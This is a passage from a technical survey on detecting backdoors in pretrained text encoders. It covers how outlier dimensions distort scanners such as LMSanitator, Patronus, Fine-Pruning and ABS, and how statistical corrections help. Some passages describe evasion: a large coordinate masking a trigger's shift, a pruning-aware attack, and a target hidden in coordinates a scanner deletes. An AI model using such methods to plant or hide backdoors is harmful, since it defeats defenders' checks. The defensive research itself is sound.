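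The limit of 0.75 depends on how the encoder's mean is distributed over the coordinates. If the mean were spread evenly and the noise were normal, a coordinate would have its usual sign with probability Φ(√(A / (1 − A))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.75 when A is 0.31, and 0.91 when A is 0.64. A clean encoder with the higher value of A could match a fully aligned target at far more than 80% of coordinates. The lower figure that Wei and colleagues found would be expected if a few outlier coordinates carried most of the mean, as they do in BERT and RoBERTa. In this test, outlier dimensions therefore reduce how much anisotropy can raise a clean encoder's match rate.

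The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Coordinates of real encoders vary together, and even a slight correlation widens the distribution of the match count. If every pair of matches has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the count is

√(d · p(1 − p) · (1 + (d − 1)ρ))

For 768 coordinates and p = 0.75, the expected number of matches is 576, and a false match requires more than 614. With independent signs, the standard deviation is 12, so the threshold is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Setting ρ = 0.01 raises the standard deviation to 35, which puts the threshold only 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation then gives a false-match probability of about 14%, more than 250 times the binomial estimate.

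| Match probability | Independent signs | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.4% |
| p = 0.7 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 2% | 17% |
| p = 0.75 | 0.05% | 14% | 31% |

The figures for correlated signs are rough because the normal approximation may be inaccurate in the tail. They also assume the same p for every coordinate, and unequal probabilities with the same average would narrow the distribution somewhat.

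An average correlation of 0.01 is larger than it sounds because it is taken over nearly 300,000 pairs of coordinates. It also depends on the target's signs. If two coordinates tend to have the same sign, their matches with the target are positively correlated when the target also gives them the same sign, and negatively correlated when it gives them opposite signs. These contributions mostly cancel for a target chosen without regard to the encoder. The average approaches 0.01 only if the target lies partly along one of the directions in which clean vectors vary most. A target that aligns with neither the mean nor those directions avoids both problems.

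False candidates are the greater danger. Suppose the search on a clean encoder finds a vector that differs from ordinary outputs mainly in one outlier coordinate. Nearly all its other coordinates would have their usual signs, so p would be close to its maximum. A defender who used this vector to filter inputs could reject many clean texts, and those rejections would seem to confirm a backdoor.

The test performed well with real target vectors. In four examples that Wei and colleagues examined, an 80% threshold produced no false rejections, and trigger removal lowered average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. They report that clean texts typically match less than 70% of the signs and triggered texts more than 90%. But if each sign matched independently with p = 0.5, 99.9% of clean texts would match between 44% and 56% of the signs. If clean texts come near 70%, the assumptions behind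 the published probabilities are wrong even where the test works.

### How one coordinate can hide a change

The same geometry can also make a scanner miss a backdoor. In the same example, one coordinate of a clean encoder's output always equals r, and the other 767 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If an input replaces all 767 with unrelated values and leaves the large coordinate unchanged, the expected cosine between the old and new vectors is r² / (r² + 767), the same as for two unrelated texts. That cosine is below 0.4, Patronus's threshold for a shift, only if r is less than about 23. For much larger r, it is close to 1 even though 767 of the 768 coordinates have changed.

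The scanner has lost statistical power, so it detects fewer backdoored models at the same false alarm rate. How much power it loses depends on whether the large coordinate is constant. A constant coordinate compresses all the cosines into a narrow range near 1 but keeps their order. A fixed threshold of 0.4 then detects nothing, but one set from the same encoder's clean spread could still work.

If the large coordinate varies between texts, it adds noise that no choice of threshold can remove. Take squared distance as the score, and let the large coordinate have a standard deviation of 20. A change that halves the variance of the other 767 coordinates lowers the expected squared distance between two texts by 767:

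| Score for one pair of texts | Standard deviation of the score | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the large coordinate | 78 | 9.8 |
| With the large coordinate | 1,134 | 0.7 |

A single pair would be enough to detect the change if the large coordinate were absent. The coordinate hides the drop within ordinary variation, so a defender would have to average about 20 independent pairs for the drop to reach three standard deviations. Scanners that average over many texts can recover much of the lost sensitivity, but a monitor that judges one input at a time cannot.

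Outlier dimensions can distort cosine similarity and Euclidean distance to very different degrees in the same layer. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their deletion test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the coordinate with the highest variance. The table gives the share of the variation in BERT's original scores that the remaining coordinates explain.

| BERT layer | Cosine variation explained | Distance variation explained |
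|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 99% |
| 10 | 12% | 76% |
| 11 | 5% | 43% |
| 12 | 21% | 99% |

In the last layer, one coordinate largely determines which tokens look alike by cosine but has almost no effect on which are close by distance. Differences in vector length may explain this. Suppose the large coordinate is always 28 and the other coordinates of any two tokens are orthogonal. Two tokens have a cosine of 0.67 if the squares of each one's other coordinates sum to 384, but only 0.34 if they sum to 1,534. The constant coordinate therefore makes shorter vectors look more alike by cosine, while it cancels out of the distance.

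This would favour LMSanitator's squared differences over Patronus's cosines for a scan of BERT's last layer, at least with respect to masking. But the measurements cover tokens throughout the text, and the [CLS] vector may behave differently. The question also remains open for RoBERTa and XLNet, because Timkey and van Schijndel's published cosine values for these two models match the distance values to three decimal places in every layer, which looks like a copying error.

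### When the target overwrites the outlier

In all these examples of masking, the trigger leaves the large coordinate in place. The usual attacks remove it, because they specify a target value of +1 or −1 for every coordinate, including the outliers.

The outlier can account for much of the attacker's loss because POR and NeuBA minimize the squared distance to the target. If a clean vector has one coordinate at 28 and 767 ordinary ones with a standard deviation of 1, the large coordinate accounts for about a third of the initial loss. With the values of XLNet's dominant coordinate, its share would be about 96%. Training therefore strongly pushes the outlier toward its target value.

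Once it does, the outlier makes the backdoor easier to see. The cosine between the clean vector and the target is close to zero, since one coordinate out of 768 can contribute at most about 0.04 to it. The squared distance includes the outlier's full drop from r to 1, so a larger clean outlier produces a larger shift.

Zhao and colleagues' results on BERT fit this account. For the six planted triggers they list in one POR-1 model, S₁ was between −0.03 and 0.17. If the attack had kept the shared mean and changed only the rest, S₁ would have stayed around 0.7. The triggers must have overwritten most of the mean, including any part that lay in outlier coordinates.

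Layer normalization could make overwriting harder in some encoders. At a coordinate with a large learned bias, triggered text can reach the target only if the normalized value, multiplied by the scale, cancels the bias. At BERT-base's coordinate 308, that value would have to be unusually large because the bias is large and the scale is small. Training can change the bias and the scale, but that would also alter the clean outputs, which the attacker wants to preserve. A backdoored encoder may therefore keep part of an outlier even though its target value is +1 or −1.

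It can be hard to tell whether LMSanitator converges on XLNet because the backdoor is conspicuous or because the threshold is lenient. In a comparison on backdoored models, all 20 restarts converged on both XLNet-base and XLNet-large, compared with 4 of 20 on each RoBERTa model. A backdoor that overwrites a huge outlier would produce a shift that is easy to find. However, the shift threshold that Wei and colleagues list for XLNet-base is 0.1, and a change of 8.8 in one coordinate is enough to reach it. For a coordinate that averages 180, that is about 5%, which a soft prompt might well cause in a clean model. The 480 clean models in their detection test did not include any XLNet models.

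## Neuron-based signs of a backdoor and benign outliers

LMSanitator and Patronus assess an encoder by its whole output vector. Other methods, most built for image classifiers, compute a number for each unit, such as its average activation or the size of its weights, and flag units with extreme values. Such a rule is called a neuron-based signature. Outlier dimensions in clean transformers are extreme by some of these measures but not others, so the risk of a false alarm depends on the rule.

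### Neurons and coordinates

A "unit" of a transformer can be a neuron or a coordinate. A feed-forward neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward step. BERT-base has 3,072 of them per layer, and neuron j computes

aⱼ = g(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

where h is the token's vector, wⱼ and bⱼ are learned weights, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The neuron then adds aⱼ times a learned list of 768 numbers to the token's vector. A coordinate is one of the 768 positions in that vector. One neuron can therefore write to every coordinate, and one coordinate collects contributions from every neuron.

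Outlier dimensions are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, while most neuron-based rules come from convolutional image networks, whose channels are more like feed-forward neurons. Each layer adds its results to the vector it receives, so coordinate 308 is the same position in every layer, whereas neuron 17 in layer 3 has no special connection to neuron 17 in layer 4.

A task-agnostic backdoor need not produce any extreme coordinate in the output vector. The target vectors usually consist of +1s and −1s, and in the published patterns every coordinate lies less than 2.7 standard deviations from the vector's mean. In a clean XLNet vector, the dominant coordinate can lie more than 27 standard deviations from the mean. If training reproduced the targets exactly, such clean vectors would look more abnormal than the triggered ones in a search for extreme coordinates. However, a single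 neuron deeper in the network could in principle detect the trigger and write the whole target vector.

### Units that are silent on clean inputs

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, build on the observation that triggers often activate neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean data and record each unit's average activation.
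2. Remove units one by one, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy after each removal.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen level.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

They tested it on the last convolutional layer of three networks. Pruning alone, with a 4% limit on lost accuracy, cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Adding the fine-tuning step lowered the rate to 2% for spoken digits and 29% for traffic signs.

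Fine-Pruning repairs a network without testing whether it had a backdoor. A scanner could count silent units to detect one, but clean networks probably have many silent units too. In the Fine-Pruning experiments, the backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been pruned, and clean accuracy had barely changed by then.

A benign outlier dimension would normally not satisfy this rule, because it is among the most active units, but one with negative values might. The networks in the study used ReLU, an activation function whose output is never negative, but a transformer's coordinates can be strongly negative. RoBERTa's coordinate 77 usually has the lowest value in the vector, so ranking by signed average would place it among the first to be removed. Removing such a coordinate from every layer could ruin accuracy and end the procedure before it reached the backdoor. Ranking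 by average magnitude avoids this problem.

### Pruning a poisoned BERT

Zhao and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to backdoored BERT models on nine classification tasks. The table gives the attack's success rate before and after. The averages come from their published figures for each task.

| Model | Nine-task average | After pruning | Sentiment (SST-2) | After pruning | Offensive language (OLID) | After pruning |
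|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuBA | 45% | 18% | 76% | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| POR-1 | 90% | 54% | 100% | 48% | 100% | 98% |
| POR-2 | 91% | 46% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 99% |
| No backdoor | 11% | – | 8% | – | 31% | – |

The last row is above zero because even a clean classifier mislabels some texts that contain the trigger words. Clean accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Pruning weakened the backdoors but seldom removed them, and the results varied greatly between tasks. POR-1 still succeeded on 98% of the offensive-language texts but on only 3% of the texts in one spam test. Because Fine-Pruning also retrains the model, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing silent units.

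The backdoor also does not depend only on the last layer. When Zhao and colleagues reset the weights of the last layer, the pooler or both, POR-1's average success rate fell only from 90% to 86%. A scan of only the last layer's neurons could therefore miss the units that detect the trigger.

### Does damage show that a unit is benign?

Kovaleva and colleagues showed that removing outlier dimensions can severely damage a clean encoder. But a unit whose removal hurts clean performance is not necessarily benign, because normal behaviour and the backdoor may share units.

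Fine-Pruning, by Liu and colleagues, includes an attack that breaks this assumption. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its inactive units and trains the backdoor into the remaining ones. The attacker then restores the removed units with lower biases so that they stay inactive. A defender who prunes the least active units removes only these units at first. Disabling the backdoor then requires pruning units that the network also needs for clean inputs. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. In the speech network, reducing the attack's success to 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

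Sharing units makes the backdoor more vulnerable to fine-tuning on clean data, which then changes the units that carry it. Fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor from the face network but only reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 52% in the speech network.

The damage from removing a coordinate also depends on the task. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing BERT-base's coordinate 308 after fine-tuning lowered the score by 23.4 points on a sentence-similarity test but only 2.2 on a grammar test, while removing coordinate 381 lowered it by 4.4 and 22.2 points, respectively. A defender who tried only one of these tasks would underestimate the effect of removing one of the coordinates.

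If disabling a unit harms the model's performance, the unit has a normal function, but it could also serve a backdoor. An attacker who starts from a clean checkpoint inherits its outlier dimensions and could make the backdoor depend on them.

### Units that drive a label

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, look for neurons that can force a classifier to choose a particular label. ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, works as follows:

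1. It runs the network on at least one clean input per label and records all activations.
2. It varies one neuron's value while holding the rest of that layer fixed, and measures how much each label's score rises.
3. For each label, it takes the smallest rise over all the inputs. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the label with the largest rise and the runner-up.
4. For the top ten neurons, it searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron strongly while changing the others in its layer as little as possible.
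5. It flags the model if such a pattern sends an unusually large share of clean inputs to one label.

The ranking uses the gap because a benign neuron often represents a feature that several labels share, while a compromised neuron tends to raise only the attacker's label. The search for a pattern then rules out benign neurons that cannot change independently of their neighbours.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean image models. In some clean models, the recovered pattern converted 80% of the inputs, not far below the 90% to 100% in backdoored models of the same architectures. Some of these patterns resembled deer antlers, which the networks had learned as a strong sign of a deer. These patterns are the image-model counterpart of the natural backdoor feature in CLIP's text encoder.

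ABS needs labels, so a defender could not apply it directly to an encoder without a classification head. Layer normalization would cause another problem. Suppose the defender sets one coordinate to 100 while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1. If the next step adds little to the vector, normalization divides it by about 3.7, which shrinks the other coordinates to 27% of their usual size. Two unrelated texts would then have an expected cosine of about 0.93. Strong stimulation of any coordinate, outlier or not, would thus give later layers similar inputs for all texts, and all texts could get the same label as a result.

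A benign outlier in a fine-tuned classifier might pass the stimulation stage even without such extreme values. Rudman and colleagues found single coordinates that separate a task's classes almost as well as the full model, and moving such a coordinate could push most texts towards one label. ABS would still have to find an input that moves this coordinate without changing the others much. The ABS experiments covered only image models, so it is unknown whether such an input exists for a benign outlier.

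ABS may not transfer easily to other architectures. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that ABS produces many false positives on spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses. The paper attributes this to the lack of the sharp bends that ReLU creates in a neuron's response. BERT uses a smooth function instead of ReLU, so a defender would need to check the method on clean BERT models before using it.

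### Channels with unusually large gain

A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, therefore look for channels that amplify their input unusually strongly. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. An upper bound for a channel is the norm of its own weights times the norms of all earlier layers. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so the method compares only the channels' own weights. It removes channel k if

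σ(Wₖ) > μ + u · s

where σ(Wₖ) is the norm of the channel's weights, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of these norms in the layer, and u is the cutoff.

The method needs no data and took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. On a small image dataset, with a cutoff of u = 3, it reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Cutoffs between 3 and 4 generally worked, but the best cutoff for the VGG-16 network was about 9, which did not work for the other architectures. *BadCLIP* (2023), which attacks the image-and-text model CLIP through learned prompts, reports that this pruning could not remove its backdoor while keeping accuracy high.

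Zheng and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, but a benign outlier dimension would probably satisfy their rule in some parts of BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues ran a similar test on clean encoders, summing the absolute weights in each row of a matrix and selecting rows whose sums were at least three standard deviations from the mean. The same coordinates repeatedly stood out in different components of the model. Zheng and colleagues' test differs mainly in using another norm and flagging only large values.

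A rule that flags high gain can miss a coordinate with a large layer-normalization bias, because the bias does not make the output more sensitive to the input. In BERT-base's last layer, for example, a rule based on the scales would rank coordinate 308 as the least suspicious, despite its extreme bias.

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2020) prune image networks by a unit's largest activation anywhere in its activation map, because they found that backdoors affect this maximum more than measures that combine all the values. This rule would also remove a coordinate with a benign massive activation early. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 100 at the first token of a text and 0.5 at the other 127. Its maximum is 200 times that of a coordinate that is 0.5 everywhere, but its average is only about 2.6 times as large. Fine-Pruning, by contrast, would keep this coordinate because it is active on clean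 text.

### Classifiers trained on logits or attention

Some detectors are trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. One is TABDet, which Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*. The detector is task-agnostic in that it handles text classification, question answering and named entity recognition. It still needs a model with a task head, because it uses the model's logits, the scores from which a model computes its answer. Lyu and colleagues chose logits because attention weights and neuron outputs vary more between tasks and architectures.

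To test a text classifier, TABDet inserts 62,599 candidate phrases into eight clean texts, at the front and at the rear, producing about a million altered texts. It condenses the classifier's scores for these texts into quantiles and histograms, which a small neural network uses to label the classifier clean or backdoored. The candidates need not include the real trigger, because related phrases can partly activate the backdoor.

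Lyu and colleagues show that clean and backdoored models differ in the lowest 0.01% of scores for the correct label, or about 100 of the million scores. The condensing step therefore keeps more detail at the ends of the distribution than in the middle.

TABDet has no fixed rule that an outlier dimension could trigger, because it never examines these dimensions directly. Such a dimension could still affect the result by making a clean classifier give extreme scores to a few odd inputs. The detector can learn to ignore this behavior if the clean classifiers in its training set share it, but it has had no chance to do so for an unfamiliar architecture.

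*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) also presents AttenTD, an attention-based detector. In backdoored models, the trigger draws attention away from the tokens that some attention heads normally focus on. AttenTD inserts neutral words and checks for this abnormal shift.

Clean BERT models also concentrate their attention on a few tokens, a pattern that Puccetti and colleagues linked to the outlier dimensions. A detector that measured only concentration could therefore mistake a clean model for a backdoored one. A shift in attention towards a newly inserted ordinary word is a more specific sign of a backdoor. A clean model might also shift its attention this way if the inserted word has a high value at an outlier coordinate, but this is speculation.

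### Chance and persistence

Any rule that searches many units will find some extreme values by chance. A normally distributed value has a 0.27% chance of lying more than three standard deviations from the mean. Among 768 independent coordinates, a three-sigma rule flags about two on average (768 × 0.0027 = 2.1) and has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. A scanner that reported every model with a flagged coordinate would raise a false alarm on most clean models after checking a single layer. Among a layer's 3,072 feed-forward neurons, the rule would flag about eight.

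Persistence across layers is far more informative. If the 12 layers of BERT-base were independent, the probability of a given coordinate being flagged in at least six of them would be about 4 × 10⁻¹³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for any of the 768 coordinates. Under this assumption, chance therefore cannot explain even a few persistent coordinates.

But benign outliers persist across layers too, as coordinates 308 and 381 of BERT-base show. Persistence distinguishes stable features, benign or malicious, from noise. A backdoored encoder made from a clean checkpoint will also probably keep that checkpoint's persistent coordinates. The test can't be applied to feed-forward neurons, because they have no counterparts in other layers.

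### Masking and the anomaly index

A very large benign coordinate can also hide a suspicious one by inflating the standard deviation. Take a vector with one coordinate at 180, as in XLNet, and 767 others that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The standard deviation of all 768 values is about

√(180² / 768 + 0.77² − 0.23²) ≈ 6.5

where 0.23 is their mean. If one of the ordinary coordinates now takes the value 5, it lies more than six of its usual standard deviations from zero. But measured against the inflated standard deviation, it scores only 0.7, and a three-sigma rule misses it.

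The median absolute deviation, or MAD, avoids this problem. It is the median distance of the values from their own median, so a single huge value hardly affects it. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. In this example, the MAD is about 0.52, and the rescaled value is 0.77:

| Coordinate's value | Score with the standard deviation | Score with the MAD |
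|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| 180 | 27.5 | 234 |

Many moderately abnormal units can mask one another in the same way. If k of n units share the same extreme value and the others are all zero, each extreme unit has a standard score of √((n − k) / k). With 768 units, this score falls below 3 when 77 or more are extreme. A three-sigma rule could therefore miss a backdoor that changes a tenth of the units equally, however large the change. The MAD can remain reliable with a much larger group of extreme units, as long as they are a minority.

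Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers, made this kind of score popular in backdoor detection. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to any image. A backdoored label should need a much smaller patch than the others. The anomaly index of label i measures how unusual its patch size xᵢ is:

anomaly index = |xᵢ − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

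The scanner flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. (*BadCLIP* states this inequality the other way round, but then treats very small scores as a pass.)

For example, suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes 12, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 54, 55 and 60. The median is 48.5 and the MAD is 6, so the smallest patch has an index of 36.5 / 8.9, or 4.1. Its ordinary standard score is only 2.7. With ten values that score can never exceed 3, so a three-sigma rule would never flag anything.

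The cutoff of 2 suits a short list of labels better than a long list of coordinates. Even with only ten normally distributed patch sizes and a known spread, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the median about 21% of the time. Among 768 normally distributed coordinates, about 35 would have an index above 2 by chance. A scanner that checks coordinates would therefore need a much higher cutoff.

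In the XLNet example, however, a higher cutoff cannot exclude the benign outlier without also excluding the suspicious coordinate. Using the MAD raises the suspicious coordinate's score from 0.7 to 6.5, but the benign coordinate scores 234.

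## Correcting scores for shared directions and outlier dimensions

The median absolute deviation stops one huge value from distorting the scores of single units, but it does not help a scanner that compares whole vectors. A defender using such a scanner can first transform the vectors to reduce the influence of the shared mean and the outlier dimensions. The table lists six ways to do this. In it, v is an output vector, m is the mean vector of clean texts, σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i, u₁ to u_D are the top principal components (the directions along which clean vectors vary most), and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of coordinates varies together.

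| Correction | Corrected vector | Numbers to estimate for 768 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | v − m | 768 |
| Standardizing | (vᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ for each coordinate | 1,536 |
| Deleting coordinates | v with the chosen coordinates set to 0 | none, given a list |
| Removing top principal components | w − (w · u₁)u₁ − … − (w · u_D)u_D, where w = v − m | 768 for the mean and 768 per component |
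| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2) (v − m) | 296,064 |
| Ranking | each vᵢ becomes its rank among the coordinates of v | none |

Most of the evidence on these corrections comes from research on semantic similarity. No published study appears to have added any of them to LMSanitator or Patronus, so their effect on a scan has to be calculated.

### Subtracting the mean

In the backdoored BERT that Zhao and colleagues measured, the average cosine is 0.69 between different clean texts and 0.99 between different texts with the same trigger, a gap of 0.30. Under the mean-plus-noise model, if the vectors are scaled so that clean ones have an average squared length of 1, the clean mean m accounts for 0.69 of that and the noise for 0.31. Subtracting m from the clean vectors leaves only the noise, so the model predicts that the average cosine between clean texts would fall to about 0.

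If triggered vectors are as long as clean ones, they share a vector t with an energy of 0.991 and have noise of only 0.009. Their average cosine with clean vectors is 0.084, so m · t is also about 0.084. After subtraction, the triggered vectors share t − m, which has the energy

|t − m|² ≈ 0.991 + 0.688 − 2 × 0.084 ≈ 1.51

Two triggered texts then have an expected cosine of 1.51 / (1.51 + 0.009), or 0.99, and the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.99. The result stays at 0.99 or above for triggered vectors of any length, so the assumption about length hardly matters. This result is derived from published averages, and nobody has measured it.

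The mean has to come from clean texts alone. If half of the texts used to compute it contained the trigger, the clean texts would still have an average cosine of about 0.55 after subtraction.

A related correction removes only each vector's component along the mean, leaving v − (v · m̂)m̂, where m̂ is m scaled to length 1. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, compared this projection with subtraction on 38 sentence-embedding models. Projection did better on search tasks in 35 models and on classification tasks in 23. They attribute the difference to errors in the estimated mean, since projection cancels any error in the mean's length.

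The next table shows another way the two corrections differ for a scanner. It gives the results of Patronus's two tests on a clean encoder with an average similarity of 0.954, like RoBERTa-base, and on the backdoored BERT. Each cell lists S₁, the test for shift (threshold 0.4), followed by S₂, the test for concentration (threshold 0.9).

| Effect of the inserted word | Raw vectors | Mean subtracted | Mean projected out |
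|---|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder: replaces the noise with unrelated noise | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Clean encoder: adds one vector to every text, with half the energy of a typical vector | 0.82, 0.97 | 0.29, 0.92 (flagged) | 0.29, 0.92 (flagged) |
| Clean encoder: reverses the shared mean | −0.91, 0.95 (flagged) | 0.11, 0.99 (flagged) | 1, 0 |
| Backdoored BERT: planted trigger | 0.08, 0.99 (flagged) | about 0, 0.99 (flagged) | about 0, 0.99 (flagged) |

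Both corrections stop ordinary words from passing the test for concentration. Projection also removes the false alarm when an input flips a single outlier coordinate that holds most of the mean. But both corrections create a false alarm that the raw vectors do not produce. In this encoder, the noise has less than 5% of the energy, so once the mean is removed, even a moderate change that all texts share looks like a collapse. A defender who corrects the vectors therefore cannot keep thresholds chosen for raw ones.

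Comparing scatter avoids this error. The defender computes the mean squared distance between the vectors of texts with the inserted word and their own mean, then divides it by the same figure for clean texts. Under the same assumptions, this ratio is about 0.03 for the planted trigger and 1 for the added vector. If the final layer normalization shrinks the longer vector back to its usual length, the ratio for the added vector is still 0.67.

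Two thousand sentences are enough to estimate the mean, since the error has only 1/2,000 of the energy of the noise, but the kind of sentence may matter. Ren and colleagues found that the mean hardly changed across languages and prompts in sentence-embedding models, but it may vary more in pretrained encoders. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues measured how similar sentences are in multilingual BERT, and found an average similarity of 0.49 between English Wikipedia sentences and 0.69 between Swahili ones. The safest choice is to compute the mean from the same kind of text that the scan uses.

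### Standardizing and deleting coordinates

Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but leaves its variation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested how much this matters in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They averaged each word's vectors over several hundred sentences and compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of similarity. Subtracting the mean brought the cosines closer to the ratings in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with very high variance still determined the cosine.

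Standardization worked best, improving agreement with the ratings in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Afterwards, the late layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The late layers had contained the information before standardization, but a few coordinates had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

Standardizing the coordinates would also recover the statistical power that a scanner loses when one coordinate is large and variable. In the earlier example, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 20 reduced the visible effect of a halved variance from 9.8 standard deviations to 0.7. After standardization, that coordinate has the same weight as each of the other 767, and the effect returns to 9.8. A sample of 2,000 sentences is enough to estimate each coordinate's standard deviation to within about 2%.

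Standardization can also cause mimicry when a coordinate barely varies on clean text. Suppose a coordinate is always close to 28, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and some unusual but harmless inputs lower it to 20. Its standardized value is then −80, which adds 6,400 to the vector's squared length, while the other 767 coordinates together add about 767. Any two of these inputs would have an expected cosine of about 0.89, even in a clean encoder. Capping the standardized values or setting a minimum for σᵢ would prevent this.

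Deleting the outlier dimensions is simpler but less effective. Hämmerl and colleagues studied layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, where coordinate 588 contributes 0.77 of an average cosine of 0.92. They used the layer's sentence vectors to match sentences with their translations:

| Correction | Average cosine | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 50.4% |
| Coordinate 588 deleted | – | 53.0% |
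| 18 large coordinates deleted | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| Whitening | about 0 | 70.0% |

The list of coordinates does not transfer well. In multilingual BERT, the largest outliers are coordinates 227 and 195 in layer 8 but 423 and 731 in the output layer. An attacker could also evade a scanner that uses a fixed list by making the target vector differ from clean vectors only in the deleted coordinates. The scanner would detect no difference, but the victim's classification head would still receive it. In a fine-tuned model, a deleted coordinate may even be the one that separates the classes, as Rudman and colleagues found for some tasks.

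### Removing principal components

Large variance can also lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, and standardizing or deleting individual coordinates would not remove it. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) therefore subtract the mean from word vectors and then remove the few directions along which they vary most. They suggest removing about one direction per hundred coordinates, so seven for BERT-base.

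The result depends heavily on how many directions are removed. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, most layers improved, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, and no number helped much in GPT-2's last layer.

Parupudi suggests measuring the share of total variance held by an encoder's most variable coordinate to tell whether the encoder needs this correction. In nine encoders where the share was above 1%, removing the ten leading directions raised the average correlation between cosine and the correct answers from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions from these encoders had little effect. In ten encoders below 1%, removing the leading directions lowered the average correlation by 0.014, because those directions held useful information.

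In a backdoor scan, the direction with the most variance may come from the backdoor, a risk that did not arise in these studies. If half of the texts used to compute the components contain the trigger, about 70% of the variance would lie along the line between clean and triggered vectors, judging by the averages for the backdoored BERT. The correction would remove that direction first, erasing the shift caused by the trigger. The components, like the mean, therefore have to be computed from clean texts.

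### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. It divides each vector's component along a principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction. The Mahalanobis distance is the length of the whitened vector, and its square is

M(v) = (v − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − m)

This distance gives every direction the same weight, so no outlier dimension can dominate it. The main objection to equal weighting is that it can amplify noise. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the average variance may contain only noise, and whitening magnifies it a hundredfold relative to a direction with average variance.

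Evidence that whitening helps is mixed. It raised XLM-R's matching accuracy by almost 20 points, but Ren and colleagues found that it lowered the average score of each of the five sentence-embedding models they tested by 0.6 to 5.2 points. The type of model probably explains much of the difference. Sentence-embedding models are already trained to make cosine reflect meaning, whereas XLM-R had only its general pretraining, like most of the encoders a scanner examines. Hämmerl and colleagues also computed the correction from the same sentences they tested. This guarantees an average cosine near 0 on those sentences, but the result may not carry over to new text.

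Whitening can change a test's conclusions. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) applied it before testing word vectors for social bias. Some of the measured biases grew and others shrank, and more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost statistical significance.

Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance from 100,000 samples. A defender with 2,000 sentences would have to estimate almost 300,000 numbers from them. For normally distributed vectors, standard formulas give the size of the error:

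| Texts used | Range of estimated variances where the true value is 1 | Average M for new clean texts, relative to its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.0004 to 3.9 | 27 times |
| 2,000 | 0.14 to 2.6 | 1.6 times |
| 10,000 | 0.52 to 1.6 | 1.08 times |
| 100,000 | 0.83 to 1.2 | 1.01 times |

When Σ is estimated from 2,000 sentences, the squared distance M of new clean texts is therefore about 60% too large, and the distance itself about 27% too large, while the distances of the sentences used for the estimate look normal. A defender who set a threshold on those same sentences would reject far too many new clean ones. Setting the threshold on separate clean texts helps, as does blending Σ with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction, which limits how much whitening can magnify noise.

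A rule that looks for extreme coordinates can still flag some after whitening. Hämmerl and colleagues found coordinates beyond three standard deviations in the whitened vectors. These outliers were small, often different from the original ones, and could change when the transformation was recomputed.

### Comparing ranks

Rank correlation needs no reference texts. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. A coordinate of 180 becomes the highest of 768 ranks, and no single coordinate can contribute more than about 0.4% of a perfect correlation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that using ranks improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization did.

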